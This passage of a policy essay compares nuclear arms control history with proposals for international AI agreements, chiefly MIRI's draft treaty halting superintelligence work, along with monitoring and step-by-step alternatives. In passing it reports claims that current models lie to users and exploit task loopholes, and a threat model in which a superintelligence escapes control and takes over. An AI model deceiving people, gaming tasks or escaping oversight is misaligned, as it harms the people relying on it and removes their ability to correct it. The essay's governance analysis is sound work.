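Summerscales gives much of the credit to national technical means. These cannot explain the timing of the 1963 treaty, because American aircraft had been collecting debris from Soviet tests since 1949, but they were essential to SALT I. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from satellites in August 1960, and missile silos and submarines are large, take a long time to build and are easy to count from above. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that neither side sent inspectors under SALT I. Both relied on satellites and presumably spies,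 and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

Baker also finds that the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles in 1987, and for the long-range missiles they valued more in 1991. Each system gave officials experience that made the next one easier to accept. This is good evidence for taking agreements in steps, and little of it depends on a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

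The agreements of 1972 owed most to parity, a rough equality in nuclear forces. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the United States had a large lead. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union built missiles very quickly and put off President Johnson's proposals for talks until it could negotiate as an equal. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, wanted to stop the Soviet build-up, but the Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against new weapons. In August 1969 his missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. By 1971 he needed a foreign policy success, and he accepted a deal he privately doubted.

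The parity explanation is a problem for both readings. If Moscow would limit its missiles only after it had caught up, an earlier treaty would have needed to promise it equality in some other way. But fear of war was not enough to produce limits either, since Khrushchev and his successors spent the years after the crisis building missiles. Daley doubts that an AI race would produce anything like parity, because the leader might gain a lasting advantage.

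The Non-Proliferation Treaty had its own causes. Both superpowers feared a West German bomb and expected to lose influence if many smaller countries could threaten nuclear war. China's first test, in October 1964, showed that even a poor country could build the weapon. When India seemed to be moving toward a bomb in 1966, Moscow and Washington compromised over how far West Germany could share in NATO's nuclear planning. Cameron argues that the two strongest countries pursued the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 partly to preserve their position.

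### Cooperation before October 1962

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. They did not resume for almost three years, apart from some Soviet tests in the first days. By the spring of 1960 their negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend while scientists improved detection. They hoped to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May.

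On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and the summit collapsed. The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when Khrushchev gave in to pressure from his military and resumed testing. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Warning events do not always produce cooperation. The U-2 incident and the Berlin crisis both reminded the two governments how easily they could go to war, and both set the talks back. An agreement followed the Cuban crisis, but anyone who studies only that case will overestimate how often crises help.

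The Antarctic Treaty also predates the Cuban Missile Crisis. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed it in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and it lets any original signatory inspect any station at any time. It is arguably the first formal agreement of the nuclear era, though Nye describes the Limited Test Ban Treaty that way.

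The Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspection in Antarctica while refusing more than three visits a year at home. It had no weapons or factories in Antarctica to hide, so foreign inspectors could do it no harm there. The Americans had nothing to lose there either. Neither government needed a crisis to see this, though the treaty also required them to give up very little.

### What the delay cost

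The agreements came after the two countries had decided to build very large arsenals, and none of those signed in the 1960s limited their size. The American figures below are totals that the US government has declassified. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, researchers who track nuclear stockpiles.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
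| 1965 | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1975 | 28,000 | 19,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1985 | 23,000 | 39,000 |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967, while the Soviet one grew almost tenfold in the 22 years after the test ban. Robichaud puts the combined total at 57,000 by the end of the Cold War.

An earlier agreement would not have prevented all of this growth. In 1963 the United States had about seven warheads for every Soviet one, and Moscow would hardly have agreed to freeze that ratio. A complete test ban would not have limited the number of warheads either, though it would have made it harder to develop the smaller ones that both sides later mounted on their missiles. The clearer harm from delay was the failure to stop one particular weapon.

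This was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which allows a single missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and that destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. A country that struck first would use up its whole force and destroy only half of its rival's. If each missile carried three warheads, the attacker could aim two warheads at every enemy silo using only 667 missiles, and would have 333 left. In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to fire first. The danger in practice was smaller, because missiles on submarines would still have survived to retaliate, but MIRVs made vulnerable land-based missiles tempting targets.

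A ban on MIRVs could be verified only for a short time. A country cannot trust a MIRV until it has flown one, and its rival can track the test flights with radar. Once the tests are over, satellite photographs still show the number of silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968. Johnson had hoped to begin arms talks that autumn, but he called them off after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, also in August.

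The talks opened in November 1969. In March 1970 a Senate committee called for a halt to MIRV tests, according to press reports cited in Nye (1987). In April the American delegation proposed banning both MIRV tests and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet delegation proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade.

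The delay of 1968 and 1969 therefore did damage, which supports the early-treaty reading on a small scale. A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest before the first test, when each side could have checked it from outside. But the United States, which was ahead in the technology, did not try very hard to get one. Cameron shows that Nixon's government used new weapons to win support for SALT I from conservatives and the Pentagon. Officials expected the country to still lead in warheads when the agreement expired in 1977, with about 3,200 on MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before it arrived.

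A narrow agreement generally leaves governments free to shift spending to weapons it doesn't cover. A government that accepts a limit on launchers can put the money into warheads, and the treaty may even speed up this shift if officials have to promise new weapons programmes to win support for it.

### Luck and the lessons of Cuba

Governments could learn from the Cuban crisis only because it ended without a war. According to his adviser and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, it would be extremely dangerous to wait for another such crisis, however useful the agreements that followed this one were.

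Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, gave luck much of the credit for the outcome: "We lucked out" (quoted in Nye 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*). American leaders did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October alone, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (Pelopidas 2017) argues that experts neglect this kind of luck and so become too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises.

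Other scholars think deterrence explains the outcome. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because the consequences of a mistake are so obvious. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought that even a few Soviet bombs were enough to deter the United States, despite its overwhelming lead. The two leaders' decisions support this view. Kennedy chose the blockade over an air strike, did not retaliate for the downed U-2, and gave up the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev kept his ships from challenging the blockade and then withdrew his missiles.

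The peaceful ending does little to settle the disagreement, and the details of what happened are much better evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a crisis like Cuba carries a one in three chance of war or a one in a hundred chance. The chance of a peaceful ending is about 67 percent under the first estimate and 99 percent under the second. Learning that there was no war should therefore raise their confidence in the second estimate only from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

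Those details suggest that deterrence and luck both mattered. Fear of nuclear war explains why Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a way out, but it does much less to explain why no officer in Cuba or on a submarine started a war before they found one. Kennedy's own estimate of the risk of war may have been too high, since he did not know how badly Khrushchev wanted to avoid it. But he also did not know about the short-range weapons in Cuba, which would have been a reason to raise his estimate.

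Even a much lower risk adds up if governments need several crises before they act. If each crisis has a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through three without war is about 73 percent. Governments and the public can also learn from less dangerous warnings. The Bravo test turned public opinion against fallout, and India's 1974 test led to stricter export controls, but neither brought the superpowers close to war. The case for waiting is much stronger if the next warning is likely to resemble these tests rather than the Cuban crisis.

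## Proposals to ban superintelligence before it exists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, and wants governments to act without waiting for a warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build such a system safely, which might take decades.

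Nobody has built superintelligence, so the draft is closer to the pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted on the hydrogen bomb than to the Baruch Plan. No government would have to surrender a weapon it already had, but governments would have to let foreigners monitor some of their most valuable computers.

### What the draft would limit

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft sets these limits:

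| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

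Developers had passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP well before MIRI proposed it. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. Under the proposal, people could keep using these models, since many are freely available and cannot be recalled, but could not train them much further.

The limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a banned model only very slowly.

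This protection would wear off if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, so the same small cluster could do two years' work in under four weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

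### How it would catch and punish violators

Verification begins with AI chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories produce all the main processors for these chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. Existing chips are harder to find. One H100 uses about as much power as a home, which makes a data centre with 100,000 of them very hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

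Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires the chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does.

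The restrictions on research would be harder to check. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Checking compliance might be manageable because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, but Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses MIRI's draft to study the problem and leaves open exactly which research should be forbidden.

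If inspectors or spies found a violation, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. These "Protective Actions" could also target countries that had never joined. A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining members could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

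An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have let a council of 15 countries approve surprise inspections by majority vote. MIRI's November draft requires consensus on a council that initially consists of only the United States and China, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. This makes the draft easier for both to accept, but it weakens inspection in the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and would presumably be suspicious if the other refused an inspection.

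Under the draft, a member with credible evidence of a violation could strike without a vote, and the council would review the strike afterwards. This in effect matches the view of the critics of Baruch's veto clause, who expected countries to decide for themselves whether to fight over a violation. The draft's examples of such action include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium plants and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, both against countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, so the threat would be harder to believe.

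### Why MIRI would not wait for a warning

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. MIRI would rather stop too early than too late because it thinks the first serious failure may be unrecoverable. Scher and colleagues believe humanity could probably survive wars, cyberattacks and other disasters caused by people misusing AI. But a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend might take control permanently, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake.

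If MIRI's argument is right, superintelligence cannot cause a crisis that governments survive and learn from, as they did with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Once a superintelligence had escaped human control, it would be too late for governments to act on the evidence that MIRI was right.

Governments may still get some warning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) itself lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the events that could prompt rapid action. Scher and colleagues point out that existing models lie to users and exploit loopholes in the tasks they are given. Weaker systems may well cause more serious accidents before anyone builds superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so governments might learn the wrong lesson, or too little, from an accident with a weaker system.

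The case for waiting therefore depends on a useful warning coming first and leaving enough time. Suppose each year there is a 20 percent chance of a warning that moves governments and a 10 percent chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, but never both in the same year. The warning would come first two times out of three. If governments then need three years to put a ban in place, there is a 73 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime. Waiting would therefore succeed only about 49 percent of the time.

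These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would use much lower ones. Governments also don't have to choose between trying for a treaty now and waiting for an accident, since they could try now and try again after one. The main risk in trying early is that a failed proposal makes the next one harder to put forward, as the Baruch Plan made it harder for American officials to suggest a simpler ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

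MIRI also has more ordinary reasons for haste. AI chips are spreading, and governments may start building secret data centres once they grasp what is at stake. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive. The draft lets people keep running existing models largely because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to speed up AI research. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the case for such light controls weakens as models take over more research. In a version published under the same title in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still describe the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warn that further advances could make it less effective.

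### What MIRI takes from nuclear history

Scher and colleagues attach historical precedents to every article of the draft. They cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for the cap on training. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships to be scrapped, to show that countries will accept limits below what they already have. They also cite a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian.

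They write that precedent shows governments can put measures like those in their plan into practice, "not that it will be effective". Scher made the same point in the talk, using the precedents to answer people who find the idea of regulating AI development crazy.

Even this modest use of history has a weakness, because rivals accepted many of the most intrusive measures on MIRI's list late in the Cold War, after decades of smaller agreements. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and notes that Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty. MIRI wants an agreement at least as intrusive, much sooner and with no end date.

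MIRI partly allows for this by describing a staged path. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and share some information, then notify each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking compliance with limits, and only then sign the full agreement. But Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it. In a note to the earlier draft, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

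In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) review arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Governments that gave up biological weapons could rely on nuclear ones. The Outer Space Treaty restricted where countries could put weapons but did not stop them from developing any. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when they barely worked and left the treaty once they looked more promising. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison have also dismissed pauses and bans as unrealistic.

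This matches the pattern among the early bans that held. The precedents MIRI cites show that each part of the draft has worked somewhere, but none is a treaty in which the strongest countries used all the parts together to give up something they badly wanted.

Scher's best answer is that superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would also destroy its owner. A government that believed this would have no use for the weapon and so would not need a substitute. But the answer works only if leaders in both Washington and Beijing believe it, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

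### Proposals that look back to 1946

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI draws much more heavily on the history of the atomic bomb. Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* launched it in July 2024 and called for a new "global federal" organisation to manage AI, inspired by the American proposal of 1946. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, writes of that proposal, "That plan failed, and humanity has lived with the consequences ever since."

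Despite its name, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has a strategy closer to Stimson's direct approach to Moscow than to Baruch's speech at the United Nations. Guerreschi thinks everything depends on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, so the coalition is trying to reach a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty jointly with Xi. By early 2026 it had ten member organisations and $60,000 in grants. That autumn it reported that it had held a meeting in Washington, switched to private consultations and made contact with four of the twelve people.

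Guerreschi also lists well-known people who have suggested or mentioned the Baruch Plan as a model, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. None of them belongs to the coalition. Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", which is not an endorsement of a particular treaty.

The campaign treats Trump as the person who must change his mind, because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, compiles Chinese statements since 2017 that express willingness to engage. Such statements are worth testing in negotiations, but they are weak evidence of what a government would sign, since Stalin also endorsed strict international control in public while he was building a bomb.

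ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, combines the two readings of nuclear history in *Cold War to Code War* (2024). The paper describes the Baruch Plan as an alternative to decades of close calls, but also praises the SALT agreements of the 1970s for building trust. For AI, it recommends starting with measures such as shared technical standards and outside audits, then moving on to a more ambitious plan.

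Neither the Baruch Plan nor SALT is as helpful an example as ControlAI suggests. Stalin would probably have refused even a fairer version of the Baruch Plan. Having foreigners run mines inside the Soviet Union would have been a real loss of sovereignty, though ControlAI calls giving up sovereignty over arms "largely symbolic". SALT gave the United States and the Soviet Union practice in monitoring a limit, but they shifted their competition to warheads, which the limit did not cover.

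By 2026 ControlAI was asking for a ban more directly, urging Canada in a campaign statement to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. According to a website that tracks AI policy, the statement's supporters include Conservative and Bloc Québécois members of parliament, several senators, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their support is evidence of growing political interest, but Canada could not deliver such a treaty without the United States and China.

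Emery-Xu and colleagues draw instead on the design of the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal plan. One of their options is an "International Monopoly", in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. As with the 1946 plan, any advanced project outside the organisation would be a violation, so a monopoly should need less intrusive monitoring. States would lose some national sovereignty.

This design is riskier for AI than for atomic plants because AI models can be copied. The 1946 consultants could spread the plants among many countries, but a host country that stole one copy of the most advanced model might have everything it needed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verified limit or an agreement to stop the technology spreading is the most feasible.

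### Which arguments need a lost chance in 1946

| Argument | Who makes it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty in 1946 could have spared the world the nuclear arms race | The Baruch coalition; ControlAI | Stalin would have accepted and kept some version of the deal |
| Governments can cap, inspect and ban dangerous technology | MIRI | Later treaties used similar measures |
| One international owner is easier to check than many national ones | Emery-Xu and colleagues | The consultants' reasoning applies to AI |
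| The first serious failure may be unrecoverable | MIRI | Superintelligence could escape control for good |
| Limits become harder to enforce each year | MIRI | Chips keep spreading and training keeps getting cheaper |

Only the argument in the top row depends on there having been a lost chance to control the bomb, and it is the weakest of the five. The coalition could drop it and still argue for a treaty, since Guerreschi also argues that a race to superintelligence threatens everyone. The coalition's name would then be an odd choice, because it commits the campaign to defending a plan that failed.

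MIRI's case for a ban does not depend on whether Stalin would ever have signed a treaty, though the failure of 1946 is still a warning about how hard such treaties are to negotiate. The argument that a failure with superintelligence would be unrecoverable shows at most that a ban is necessary, which does not make it attainable.

### Objections and replies

**Sovereignty.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies run large computer centres that they will not want foreigners to enter. The draft therefore allows less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated monitoring. But a government planning to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that inspection can ruin a digital weapon, since cyberattacks depend on secrecy in a way that a stock of explosives does not. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security harsher than it was in 1946.

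Scher and colleagues reply that owners would keep their chips and the two leading countries would keep their vetoes. Some people fear that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

The draft would prevent the United States from extending its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. China might have more reason to object, because it could not buy foreign AI chipmaking machines without American consent, and the restrictions on chip research would make it hard to catch up on its own. Soviet officials objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason, though they also faced an existing American bomb.

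*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause affects such a lead. A country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn from the leader, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. That makes a pause less risky for the United States than it looks.

Gan also finds that agreements weaken with time if compute keeps growing, because a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster and the others have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. Its draft would let the council cap yearly AI chip production, which would slow the weakening Gan describes.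 A long halt therefore probably depends on some of the draft's most expensive provisions.

A halt would delay whatever medicines and other advances more capable AI might produce. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, but would reduce it by allowing existing models and specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies the remaining delay. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably disagree.

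The money at stake will also make a ban harder to pass. Scher compared AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to phase out. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while the chip company Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Sales and stock-market value measure different things, but AI companies have far more to lose.

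Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dilemma that applies to any new technology. Governments that regulate early may target the wrong risks, but if they wait, the technology may reach people who are harder to regulate. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and the limit on unmonitored clusters rose from eight H100s in Scher's talk to sixteen in the draft three months later.

MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid building superintelligence by any means and also set numerical limits, to try to avoid the loopholes in the early bans on gas and bombing. The general ban would not be enough on its own, because a company might build superintelligence by accident, before anyone realised what the system could do. The head of the treaty's technical body could therefore tighten the limits immediately in response to a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need the approval of both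 the United States and China.

This flexibility would not help much if the plan's main technical assumption failed. MIRI's plan depends on advanced AI needing thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make, much as the 1946 plan depended on uranium being rare. China already has its own small chip industry, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new method needing far fewer chips could make the agreement much harder to enforce.

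## Proposals to build AI agreements step by step

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that several well-known plans for controlling AI "essentially repeat proposals from the nuclear era that failed." They named Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global body to control it. Each would require the leading countries to give up some sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison argued that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

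In the same essay, Kissinger and Allison also argued for haste. Arms control developed over decades, but they thought AI was spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations. They wanted restraints before countries built AI into their security systems and machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts at the time expected within five years. They thought the United States and China had a "narrow window of opportunity", because no other country could yet train the most advanced models.

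### One essay, two lessons

The first argument belongs to the step-by-step reading and the second to the early-treaty reading. Kissinger and Allison can hold both because they want early limits only on the most dangerous advances and uses of AI, and each country could keep developing the rest. They recommended a private meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, and eventually an agency like the IAEA. The IAEA owns none of the plants it inspects, so countries give up much less sovereignty to it than they would have to the international Authority proposed in 1946.

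The IAEA never limited the American and Soviet arsenals. If a machine begins to set its own objectives, it will probably do so in an American or Chinese laboratory, so an AI agency that left those laboratories alone would not address the danger that Kissinger and Allison gave as a reason to hurry. But giving the agency power over those laboratories would require the kind of sacrifice they say great powers never make.

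They are also too critical of short pauses. The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years and required no country to give up sovereignty. The participating countries kept their weapons, so it is no precedent for abolishing a technology. But it shows that rivals can pause for six months when each has some way to notice if the others start again. It is much less clear whether they could notice secret AI training in time.

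### Does a broad agreement have to wait for stability?

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparably broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of "AI stability" and of what each would gain from restraint. They also conclude from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. Hatz (2025) reports their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works.

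The point about fairness is sound, but mutual vulnerability does not explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty very well. The United States already wanted to keep other countries from building the bomb in 1946, when nobody could attack it with one. A country with a clear lead has at least as much reason to oppose new nuclear powers as a vulnerable one. Mutual vulnerability mattered more in 1972, when both sides gave up nationwide missile defences. Kissinger and Allison also list earlier restraints, including the ban on atmospheric tests and an informal understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The RAND argument is therefore a good warning about broad limits on the strongest countries, but it does not justify putting off every agreement.

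It is also unclear what AI stability would consist of. Hatz describes one candidate, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an idea from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, so neither would dare to bid for dominance. This requires each country to notice the other's project in time, and a country that feared sabotage could protect its data centres or spread them out. The superpowers tried to escape their vulnerability to nuclear attack and could not. Nobody knows whether countries could escape the vulnerability of their data centres. If they could, governments that wait for stability might wait indefinitely.

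### Small agreements on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre would start with agreements that few governments have reason to oppose. They recommend common norms for military use of AI and more talks that include engineers and the main AI companies. Their most specific suggestion is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels. It would draw on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. The new rules might cover how an armed uncrewed ship behaves near other ships and how it signals before it uses force. Other navies could check compliance by watching the ship, without inspecting its software.

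A rule of this kind works only for behaviour that others can see, and they probably could not see whether a country had given AI a role in controlling its nuclear weapons. Even a rule about visible behaviour is fragile, because the owner of the ship could change how the ship behaves with a software update just before a war.

Lamberth and Scharre, like Kissinger and Allison, give divided advice on timing. They call for patience, noting that the leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, with modest results. But they also think governments may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it. If negotiations over military AI take even close to that long, armed forces will be relying on it well before the negotiations end.

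Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project in November to look for possible agreements on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. Traditional nuclear arms control is struggling. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and negotiators would now have to deal with China as a third major nuclear power. Concern about AI has produced more momentum for cooperation than traditional arms control has, and the centre hopes to use that momentum to reduce nuclear risks as well. It will pay particular attention to what Beijing might accept.

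Perry World House argues that AI does not move too fast for diplomacy, because a new capability does little for an army until it is built into training, doctrine and routines, which takes years. An agreement reached now would therefore cover practices that are still taking shape. The companies' role could even help, because some of their testing standards are already public and negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

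That is a good answer for AI in weapons and command systems, but a much weaker one for superintelligence, because the danger MIRI describes could arise as soon as a company built the system, even if no army used it.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley examines an agreement that would cover AI laboratories. In his reference case, the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and forbid any run of that size that nobody had declared or monitored. Neither country would have to stop or slow its AI development, but each would get a warning of what the other was about to build.

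The agreement would work like this:

1. Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter.
2. They would send a narrow set of these records to a technical secretariat that the two governments ran together.
3. The secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If something did not match, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to the site.
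5. The two governments would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

Chips might eventually be able to generate cryptographic proof of how their owners had used them, without revealing the training method. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate, but Daley leaves this requirement aside to keep the case simple.

Daley thinks both governments would want such warnings only if they expect AI development to continue and don't expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each must also think that being surprised, and having to catch up in an emergency, would harm it more than secrecy would help it. If a large enough lead could be permanently decisive, the leading country would have no reason to warn its rival.

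An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose a lasting monopoly is worth 100 points to the leading country. Secrecy reduces the leader's score by 5 points on average, because an alarmed rival might start a crash programme that the leader would have to match. If a secret training run has a 10 percent chance of producing the monopoly, secrecy is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points more than declaring the run, so the leader refuses to sign. At 3 percent, secrecy is worth 3 − 5 = −2 points, so the leader signs. But if the monopoly is worth 1,000 points, the leader refuses even at a 1 percent chance.

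Two evenly matched countries would find agreement easier. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of winning the monopoly and an equal chance of losing 100 points because its rival wins it. The possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the 5 points each loses through secrecy, so both do better by declaring. The superpowers likewise limited their missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

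AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives a reason to think Daley's condition might hold. Having even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so possession matters most, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. If that remains true, a small lead will bring a small advantage, and neither side will lose much by declaring its training runs.

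MIRI expects that an AI system will eventually become capable enough to take control. If so, a government that thought it was close to that point might have more to gain than ever from hiding its work, unless it also expected to lose control of the system. Daley's agreement could therefore break down just when it was most needed.

A warning is also much weaker than a limit, since under Daley's agreement either country could declare a dangerous run and go ahead with it. But a later cap on training would need the same chip lists, records and secretariat. MIRI's hypothetical staged path also puts notification before limits.

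Better monitoring would not remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Daley points out that AI tools that are better at finding violations in a set of records are also better at working out secrets from them. If governments release less to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand still more access.

### Technical work before a deal is possible

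In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that politics obstructed the verification of nuclear agreements more than technology did, and expects the same with AI. Panda and McKeon still want the technical work to start now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange among verification experts.

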